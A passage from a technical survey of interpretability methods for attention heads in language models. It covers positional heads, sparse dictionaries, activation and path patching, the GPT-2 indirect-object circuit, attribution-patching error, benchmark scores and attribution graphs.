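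ACC++ explains only where heads attend, so its circuits leave out information that passes from one head's output into another's values. It also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs. If an MLP wrote a signal, the circuit includes the MLP but not what caused it to write that signal.

### Heads that write position

The clearest example of an output that words can't describe comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They predicted each head's output from the tokens in the text, ignoring their order, using the head's average attention from one token to another and each token's average value vector. They then ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by how much their outputs differed from the predictions.

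Five of the top seven heads write positional information, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2 (counting from 0). To isolate what they write, Adler and colleagues took each output and subtracted the head's average output for the same current token. A smooth function of position explained 90 to 99 percent of what remained. In a separate analysis, a linear function of the model's own position embeddings explained 61 to 67 percent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but by either, most of the variation is positional.

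Three of the five heads attend almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. The marker's value vector is the same at every position a head attends from, so the head can't be copying position from it. But in one head, a linear function of the position embedding predicts the attention weight on the marker with an R² of 0.996. The head therefore adds a nearly fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the current position. These attention sinks carry information about the current position through their attention weights, but little about the first token.

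The study is inconsistent about whether the heads write the position of the attended token or of the current token. For the three heads that attend to the marker, only the current token's position makes sense, because the marker is always at position zero.

Two directions account for 97 to 98 percent of each head's positional output. As the text goes on, the component along the first direction moves steadily from one extreme through zero to the other, while the component along the second traces an arc, so each position corresponds to a point on a curve.

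GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the stream at the start, and the heads add a second position code that is about as strong or stronger and lies mostly in new directions. Ten directions contain nearly all the variation in the embeddings, and only 0.2 to 18.8 percent of each head's positional output lies along those ten, so the heads are doing more than amplifying the embeddings.

To test whether the model uses this second code, the researchers removed it from the five heads' outputs and left the original embeddings unchanged. The heads' codes overlap only partly, so they removed a joint 20-dimensional subspace.

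| What the researchers removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| The position subspace, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer 1 heads that do not write position there | 0.0003 |
| A random subspace of 20 dimensions | 0.0011 |

The first rise is 38 times the second, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the heads in the second row write little in the subspace, so removing it takes little away from them. The random subspace is a somewhat better control, and the first rise is about 11 times the rise from removing it. But 20 random directions out of 768 would contain only about 3 percent of a typical vector, while the position subspace contains 88 percent of the variation in the five heads' combined output. A control that removed an equally large part of the output would be more convincing.

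The details of the damage support the researchers' reading better than the ratio does. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, and rose by 0.016 nats for tokens that start a word. It barely rose for punctuation and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. Attention patterns changed most in layer 2, so heads there probably use the code. The overall effect is small, however, since a rise of 0.0117 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.2 percent.

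Adler and colleagues found no such group of heads in Gemma-2-2B. Like most recent models, it uses rotary position encoding, which keeps absolute position out of the value vectors. Heads that write position in this way may therefore occur mostly in older designs.

The researchers still used words to interpret some outputs. For head 8 in layer 9, they took the eight outputs that differed most from the prediction and decoded the differences with a Jacobian lens, which uses the average derivative of the later layers to map a vector to the model's output. All eight differences gave words related to the document's topic, such as "Trump" and "Melania" or the names of basketball teams.

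The ranking also misses some heads whose outputs matter mainly to other heads. Several heads that attend to the previous token rank near the bottom, including some whose outputs induction heads use. These heads apply the same rule everywhere, so on average their outputs are close to what word-pair statistics predict.

### Dictionaries for attention outputs

Channels taken from a later head's weights cover only what that head can detect. A learned dictionary can cover everything in the output. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, and a common version of it computes

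z = the k largest entries of ReLU(h W_enc + b), with the rest set to zero

ĥ = z W_dec + b′

Here h is the vector to explain and ĥ is its reconstruction. Each row of W_dec is a feature, and the entries of z give the amount of each. Training minimises the squared length of h − ĥ while allowing only k features to be active at a time.

In 2024 Kissane and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the outputs of attention layers. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a dot product with the layer's output, so it splits by head and source position, as a logit does:

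share of a head and source position j = A_ij (x_j W_V W_O) · e

where e is the feature's column of W_enc. This is the head attribution score again, split by source position, with a learned direction in place of a neuron's input weights. Several heads turned out to contribute to the same feature, as He, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. If so, interpreting one head's output at a time can miss the feature, since each head writes only part of it.

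### Splitting heads into smaller units

He et al. suggest that one simple operation can be spread over several heads, and that one head can take part in several unrelated operations. For example, heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also help with acronyms and copying. The researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions.

Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of tiny heads. Each one reads a single direction and writes a single direction. At position i, its activation is

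z_i = Σ_j A_ij (x_j · w_v)

and it adds z_i w_o to the stream. Only the K units with the largest activations write anything at a given position. Training minimises the squared difference between the combined output of these units and the output of the original layer. A sparse autoencoder receives the attention output and reproduces it. This method receives only the layer's input, so it has to work out where to attend as well.

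In Pythia-160M, the researchers replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active at a time. Groups of 64 or 128 units share the same query and key weights to limit the number of parameters, but the replacement still has eight times as many as the original layer.

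Many units have narrow functions. In Pythia-160M, one completes repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", and two of the original heads contribute about equally to it. About a quarter of the units are spread over several original heads. Llama-3.1-8B has a family of units for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three of them carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a final digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a final digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. A vocabulary projection of the first unit could at best list numbers, because no token means "between 27 and 43".

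The units were about as easy to describe as sparse autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, automatic descriptions scored significantly better for the units in 6 and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

He and colleagues wanted each unit to use a single direction for its queries and keys too, but performance fell sharply when they reduced those dimensions. This is compatible with the ACC++ finding that most signals lie along one direction, because ACC++ explains one attention decision on one text. A unit has to attend correctly on every text, and the relevant directions can change from one text to the next.

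### Features anchored to words

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, tried to combine a learned dictionary with the vocabulary. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after each layer, not on the outputs of heads, and added a second term to the training objective:

loss = reconstruction error − λ × average over features of (highest cosine with any token embedding)

The new term pulls each feature towards its nearest token embedding, and λ sets how strongly. After training, each feature is named after its nearest token. The dictionary has as many features as the vocabulary has tokens, and 32 features are active at a time.

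The pull did not make the reconstructions noticeably worse. Across layers, they captured 96.5 percent of the variance in GPT-2 Small and 93.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, about as much as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 Small, 89 to 94 percent of the features had a cosine above 0.8 with some token embedding. For this test in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used a pull 50 times as strong, which aligned 92.8 percent of features in the first layer but far fewer in the last. The last layer was the least likely to match because they had anchored the features to the input embeddings, which in Llama differ from the unembedding vectors.

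Directions close to words can reconstruct the stream, but a fixed dictionary of the token embeddings themselves, similar in spirit to *Head Pursuit*, reconstructed it less accurately.

### Does the dictionary come from the model?

An anchored autoencoder is trained to align its features with words, so high alignment is not strong evidence that the model uses words at that layer. With 50,257 features in 768 dimensions, many different small sets of features can combine to give almost the same vector. An ordinary autoencoder, whose training doesn't require its features to be near words, reconstructs the residual stream about as well as an anchored one. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't determine which dictionary, if either, matches the model's own features.

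This objection applies to every learned dictionary. Franco and colleagues mention two forms of it: the data may not determine a unique set of features, and the features may change when researchers retrain the dictionary. They add that sparse autoencoders learn only from activations, not from the model's weights. Low-rank sparse attention has a further problem, because its units imitate the original layer's output with eight times as many parameters and may compute that output differently.

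The 3.5 percent of variance that the dictionary of anchored features fails to reconstruct in GPT-2 Small could be noise, or it could include a faint signal that a later head depends on. Squared error can't distinguish the two because it weights all directions equally, while later heads and neurons respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

Using singular vectors requires no training, but it forces the directions u_k of one head to be at right angles to each other, even though features in superposition overlap. If a head responds to two overlapping features, its singular vectors can't match both. Each later head also has its own singular vectors, so the same output splits into different parts depending on which head receives it.

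## Measuring a head's contribution by intervention

If a head's output means "Mary", replacing that output should make the model less likely to predict "Mary". The word lists, neuron scores and dictionary features described so far are hypotheses until someone makes such a change and gets the expected result.

Researchers learned the importance of testing explanations by intervention from their experience with attention maps. Early studies found heads that attend from verbs to their objects, or from pronouns to the nouns they refer to, and many people took these patterns as explanations of the model's answers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how experiments undermined this view. Researchers substituted very different attention patterns and got the same predictions, and removing some heads with high average attention barely affected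 performance. An explanation can therefore be plausible (it makes sense to people) without being faithful (it correctly predicts the result of an intervention).

### What to put in the head's place

To remove a head, researchers replace its output with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one different prompt.

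The choice of ablation can change the result. Suppose a head writes (4, 1) when the answer is Mary and (4, −1) when it is John, and the two cases are equally common. Later layers may use the constant 4 as a kind of bias. Zero ablation removes both the 4 and the information about the name. Mean ablation writes (4, 0), which removes only the information about the name. When the answer is Mary, resample ablation can write (4, −1), which replaces Mary with John and changes the second number by 2 instead of 1.

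A common objection to ablation is that it gives later layers inputs that the model never normally produces. In this example, neither (0, 0) nor (4, 0) occurs in an ordinary run, so a drop in performance may only show that later layers handle unusual inputs badly. Resample ablation uses a vector that the head does write in ordinary runs, but combining it with the rest of the residual stream, which comes from a prompt about Mary, may still produce an unusual input.

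In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the John and Mary sentences. They found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with averages. Each of these sentences repeats one name, so an average over them would have kept the information that a name is repeated. They instead averaged over sentences with the same wording but three different names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition.

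### Clean and corrupted prompts

Activation patching is resample ablation with a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is as similar as possible but leads to a different answer. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a component's output with its output from the other prompt, recompute everything downstream, and measure the change in a score Y. For the names task, Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

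Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two directions of patching as follows:

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the head's corrupted output)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the head's clean output) − Y(corrupted run)

Noising tests whether the head is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. These tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one has no effect, while denoising one fully restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one destroys the answer, while denoising either one restores nothing.

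### Patching one path

Activation patching measures a head's effect through every route at once. Path patching isolates the effect that a head, the sender, has through one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. Wang and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
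2. Run the clean prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output, but let the MLPs and normalisation recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would get as input in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt one last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver recomputes normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the original clean run, and average over many pairs of prompts.

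Because the MLPs recompute in step 2, a "direct" effect on the logits here includes paths through neurons. In the Paris and Rome example, this procedure would attribute to the head both its own 2 for Paris and the neuron's 6 for Rome, while direct logit attribution counts only the 2. Measuring the narrower effect would require holding the MLPs fixed as well. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to any set of paths.

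### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They made the corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three random ones.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, first patching the path from each head to the final residual stream at the last word, "to". Only a few heads had large effects, including the four that stood out in direct logit attribution. Patching heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, so the researchers called these three name-mover heads. Patching the two heads that favour the wrong name raised the difference, and the researchers called those negative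 name-mover heads.

Path patching had shown that the name movers and negative heads matter, and Wang and colleagues then used vocabulary projection as evidence of what they do. If name movers copy whatever name they attend to, their output should point towards that name's unembedding vector. It did, and more strongly when the head attended more to the name, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. With the sign reversed, the figure for the negative heads was 98 percent.

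Next, the researchers asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 matter. These inhibition heads attend from the token "to" to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

Tracing back the inhibition heads' values in the same way led to heads that detect the repeated name. The whole circuit has 26 heads:

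| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
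| Negative name-mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, called backup heads, had taken over, and the negative heads had become less negative. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the name movers. The researchers guessed that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

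Such self-repair can make patching misleading. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured noising effects on this task, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They then held various downstream components at their clean values, so that those components couldn't compensate, and averaged the results. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

### What the inhibition heads write

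An inhibition head could make the name movers attend less to the name "John" itself, or to the position where it first appeared. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both. They inserted the inhibition heads' outputs from these prompts into ordinary runs and measured the logit difference.

| Name in the inserted output | Original position | Swapped position |
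|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position signal affects the logit difference more than the name signal does. If we code each signal as 1 for original and −1 for reversed, and a random name as 0, then 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name predicts all six results to within 0.45. Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57, so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name rather than a fixed position.

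The signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Inserting their outputs from prompts with altered positions had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the inhibition heads. Inserting outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8 percent of that effect.

A vocabulary projection could at best have shown the weaker of the two signals. It would have missed the position signal, because no token means "the place where this name first appeared". The researchers found that signal by choosing prompts that varied it.

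The same table shows how much a result depends on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the inhibition heads' output lowers the logit difference by 1.10 when the corrupted prompt has a random name and by 4.54 when it has swapped positions. Both numbers are right, but each measures only the effect of information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts. Information they share, such as the cue that a name should come next, has no effect on the result.

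Good pairs are also hard to write. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes this as the main practical reason researchers keep studying the same few tasks. Earlier work also found, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), that a common gradient method selects markedly different circuits when researchers only reword the prompts for the same behaviour.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. For the first, faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

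An incomplete explanation can easily pass this test. If a model has two independent ways to get the answer, a circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. A simpler circuit, with about half the heads and without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1.

The second test, completeness, is meant to catch this. The researchers remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare what is left:

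incompleteness = |Y(circuit without K) − Y(model without K)|

If the circuit includes everything the model uses, this number should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, where the simpler circuit did much worse. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so it isn't clear what the circuit is missing.

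The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this head would then change the score. Removing each head this way changed the score by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and some heads only slightly exceeded it.

The circuit also suggested a way to make GPT-2 fail: if the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers repeated Mary's name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues admit that one could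 have thought of this attack without the circuit, but the control makes the result reasonable evidence that the errors come from repeating Mary's name.

All these tests leave the MLPs running. When the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads depend on computations that the circuit doesn't describe.

### Estimating effects with gradients

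Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. For a head,

estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient of Y with respect to the head's output

A gradient describes only tiny changes, so the estimate is exact only if Y keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the corrupted output.

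Suppose a head contributes a to a neuron, and the neuron adds max(0, a − 2) to the logit. On the clean prompt a is 1, and on the corrupted prompt it is 5. Patching the head's corrupted output into the clean run raises the logit by 3. But at a = 1 the neuron is off, so the gradient is zero, and so is the effect estimated from it.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient from one input to the other. As a goes from 1 to 5, the neuron is on for three quarters of the distance, so the average gradient is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is exactly right. In practice, researchers approximate the average with a few steps, such as the five in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each of five equal steps would give 3.2.

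The usual version interpolates between the embeddings of the two prompts, so the same runs can be used for every component. Following each head's own path from its clean to its corrupted output takes far more compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with eight billion parameters.

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching. They looked at the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a share of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

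corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the head's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y. One additional backward pass gives the product Hδ, so the researchers never have to compute all of H. The table shows the version that divides the change into five smaller steps.

| Model and task | Error of attribution patching | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
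| GPT-2 Small, names | 18% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 20% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53% | 49% |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 61% | 57% |

The correction works well for names but hardly at all for facts. In smaller models, integrated gradients also left most of the error on factual prompts, so there may be no low-compute substitute for exact patching on that kind of task.

Because of these errors, attribution patching can miss important heads. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th on the names task by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but in the original circuit it is one of the two previous-token heads.

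In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that, in an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of attribution patching's total error and each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. Researchers can therefore patch a few prompts exactly and use the errors they measure to correct the estimates for the rest. For average effects on factual prompts, this removed 75 to 79 percent of the error in two models with seven to eight billion parameters.

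### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With so many ways to choose a circuit, researchers needed a common test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB. In its circuit track, each method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 percent, then 0.2 percent and so on, and gives everything else its value from a corrupted prompt. It scores each circuit by

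faithfulness = (Y(circuit) − Y(empty circuit)) / (Y(full model) − Y(empty circuit))

The main score, called CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A second score, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the benchmark. These are some of the CPR scores, where a dash means that there was no entry:

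| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 2.08 | 0.99 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |

Integrated gradients beat plain attribution patching in all four columns, and in Qwen they also beat exact patching. This is possible because exact patching measures connections one at a time, while the benchmark removes thousands together, and their effects don't simply add up.

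Many scores are above 1, so the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers. Leaving them out is useful for finding components that help with a task, but it makes the circuit a worse description of GPT-2.

This affects how to read the 2026 leaderboard, where Matryoshka Attribution, the trained ranking of components described earlier, has a large lead. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25, only because the largest circuit is the whole model.

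Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran their own method, JuntaLearner, which trains a ranking of components by patching sets of them at the same time, on the benchmark's public test data. They added up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect score is 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, although it also recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. The better method depends on whether the aim is to find a small set of helpful components or to reproduce the model's behaviour accurately.

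They also measured two things that MIB leaves out: how much performance drops when one removes the circuit itself, and how much of that damage is specific to the task. In a separate comparison of attention heads in three models, these were the average scores:

| Method | Faithfulness | Damage from removal | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
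| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Exact patching did almost as well as JuntaLearner, whose settings the researchers had chosen using scores on these same tasks. For attention heads, then, JuntaLearner's main advantage is speed. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, but it was slower than exact patching on the smaller models.

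High scores on these tests don't establish what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test only whether a method finds the right components, and proposes one that tests explanations of those components. A faithful circuit may also contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles differently, and standard methods returned one circuit that combined both.

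### Patching part of a vector

Some experiments replace only part of a vector, such as its component along one direction. Even if this changes the answer as expected, the model may not store the relevant information in that component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the replacement can instead activate a route that the model doesn't normally use.

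For example, suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, but any other value would change the answer. The model gets the name through some other component.

The two prompts give (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 0) for John. Suppose we patch only the component along (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes. This component is 1/√2 for Mary and −1/√2 for John, so replacing Mary's with John's subtracts (1, 1) from the vector and turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The answer changes because the second number, which affects it, is no longer zero. But that number is zero for both prompts, and the first number, which carries the information, has no effect on the answer.

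Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers can still patch subspaces but need further evidence that the model uses them. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitively correct explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

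Patching the whole vector as well is a useful check. In the example, this gives (−1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged and exposes the problem. It is therefore suspicious when patching part of a head's output has a much larger effect than patching all of it. This doesn't prove there is an illusion, however, because two parts of the same output can have real effects that cancel.

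## Tracing paths through features

Patching measures how much a head matters for an answer, but researchers have to work out separately what the head's output means. Attribution graphs are meant to show both. Most nodes in such a graph are features with short descriptions, such as "first name", and each edge gives the strength of one feature's effect on another. When two features are at different positions in the text, only attention heads can carry the effect, so a head's contribution appears in the graph as links between features.

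### Building the graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

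The replacement is imperfect. With features in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model still predicted the same next token on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back the missing part of each MLP's output as an error node, which has no inputs and no description. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The repaired model gives exactly the original output, and the effect of one feature on another is now linear:

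edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s. The weight w_st sums over all routes from the vectors that s writes to the vector that the target feature t reads, through the residual stream and the heads' OV matrices. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function. For a route through a single head, the edge is the part of a head attribution score that comes from one feature at one source position.

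Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

Error nodes limit how much a graph can explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. With ten million features, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the score by 0.04 over a version with a fixed number per layer.

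A graph is also only a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder may compute the same outputs in a different way from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. When they made the same changes in the repaired model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

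### A replication on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and looked for the same mechanism.

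It found relevant features, but they were less tidy than the neurons. One of the most influential features promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another is active only for starting years from about 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. A feature that favours even numbers after odd ones ranked 6th of 146 for the answer "20", although parity is irrelevant to the task.

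Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain some of the clutter. In a 2025 review by five research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also blame the training of transcoders, which rewards sparse features but not preserving geometry. For addition, other researchers found that models arrange numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs show features that resemble entries in a lookup table. The review compares a graph to the trace of one calculation. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

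The replication is weak evidence either way about interpreting heads, because Goodfire chose a task that relies on MLPs and analysed only features at the last position.

### Exact shares without a dictionary

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, avoid error nodes by not training a dictionary at all. They split the residual stream at some layer into parts, such as one for each head's output and one for everything else. They then carry each part separately through the remaining layers. With the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, attention layers are linear and pose no problem. For MLPs, the method keeps each neuron's original activation and divides its output among the parts:

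share of part m = exp(p_m · w) / Σ_n exp(p_n · w)

where p_m is the normalised part and w the neuron's input weights. The parts always add up to the true residual stream, so each final logit splits exactly. Unlike direct logit attribution, the split includes effects that pass through later neurons.

However, the individual shares can be wrong even when they add up to the exact total. In the Paris and Rome example, the neuron adds 6 to the logit for Rome, and the head is its only input. The head's part has a dot product of 3 with the input weights, and the part for everything else is empty, with a dot product of 0. The formula gives the head e³ / (e³ + 1), or 95 percent, which is 5.7 of the 6, and gives the empty part the rest. If the layer had 32 heads and the other 31 were also empty, the head's share would fall to 39 percent, even though removing it would still remove the whole 6. The shares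 are also never negative, so a head that lowers a neuron's activation still gets credit for a small part of the neuron's output.

The resulting rankings still worked well. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the heads that DePass ranked highest damaged answers to the names task and to factual questions more than zeroing the heads ranked highest by attribution patching or by output size. Zeroing the heads that DePass ranked lowest did less damage than zeroing those ranked lowest by the other two methods.

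### What frozen attention hides

DePass, attribution graphs and the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced all hold attention weights fixed, so they can show what a head carried from one position to another, but not why it attended to the source position.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to "say Sally" features and to the logit for "Sally". These edges show that heads copied the name, but an explanation must also cover why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word. The researchers concede that older work on induction heads had already answered that question, so the graph could be seen as a step backwards on this prompt.

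Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly answers "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but not to whatever made the model choose that option. The researchers found their graphs "essentially useless" on many such prompts.

### Splitting attention into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before softmax, an attention score is bilinear: it is linear in the vector at the attending position if the other vector stays fixed, and vice versa. If a sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features, the score expands like (a + b)(c + d):

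score_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (v_f W_Q · v_g W_K) / √(head size) + terms with biases or errors

Here f runs over the features at the attending position i (the query side) and g over those at the attended position j (the key side). Each feature has an activation a and a direction v. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. It uses features that already have descriptions and may overlap, whereas ACC++ splits the same score along a head's singular vectors.

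One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", and Haiku later completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pairs contribute to the attention score: "Mary" on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. Suppose the query-side activations are 2 and 1, the key-side activations are 3 and 2, and the matching pairs have weights of 1 and 1.5. The score is then 2×3×1 + 1×2×1.5 = 9. In Haiku, the mismatched pairs contributed little, so the head was matching on two separate properties at once.

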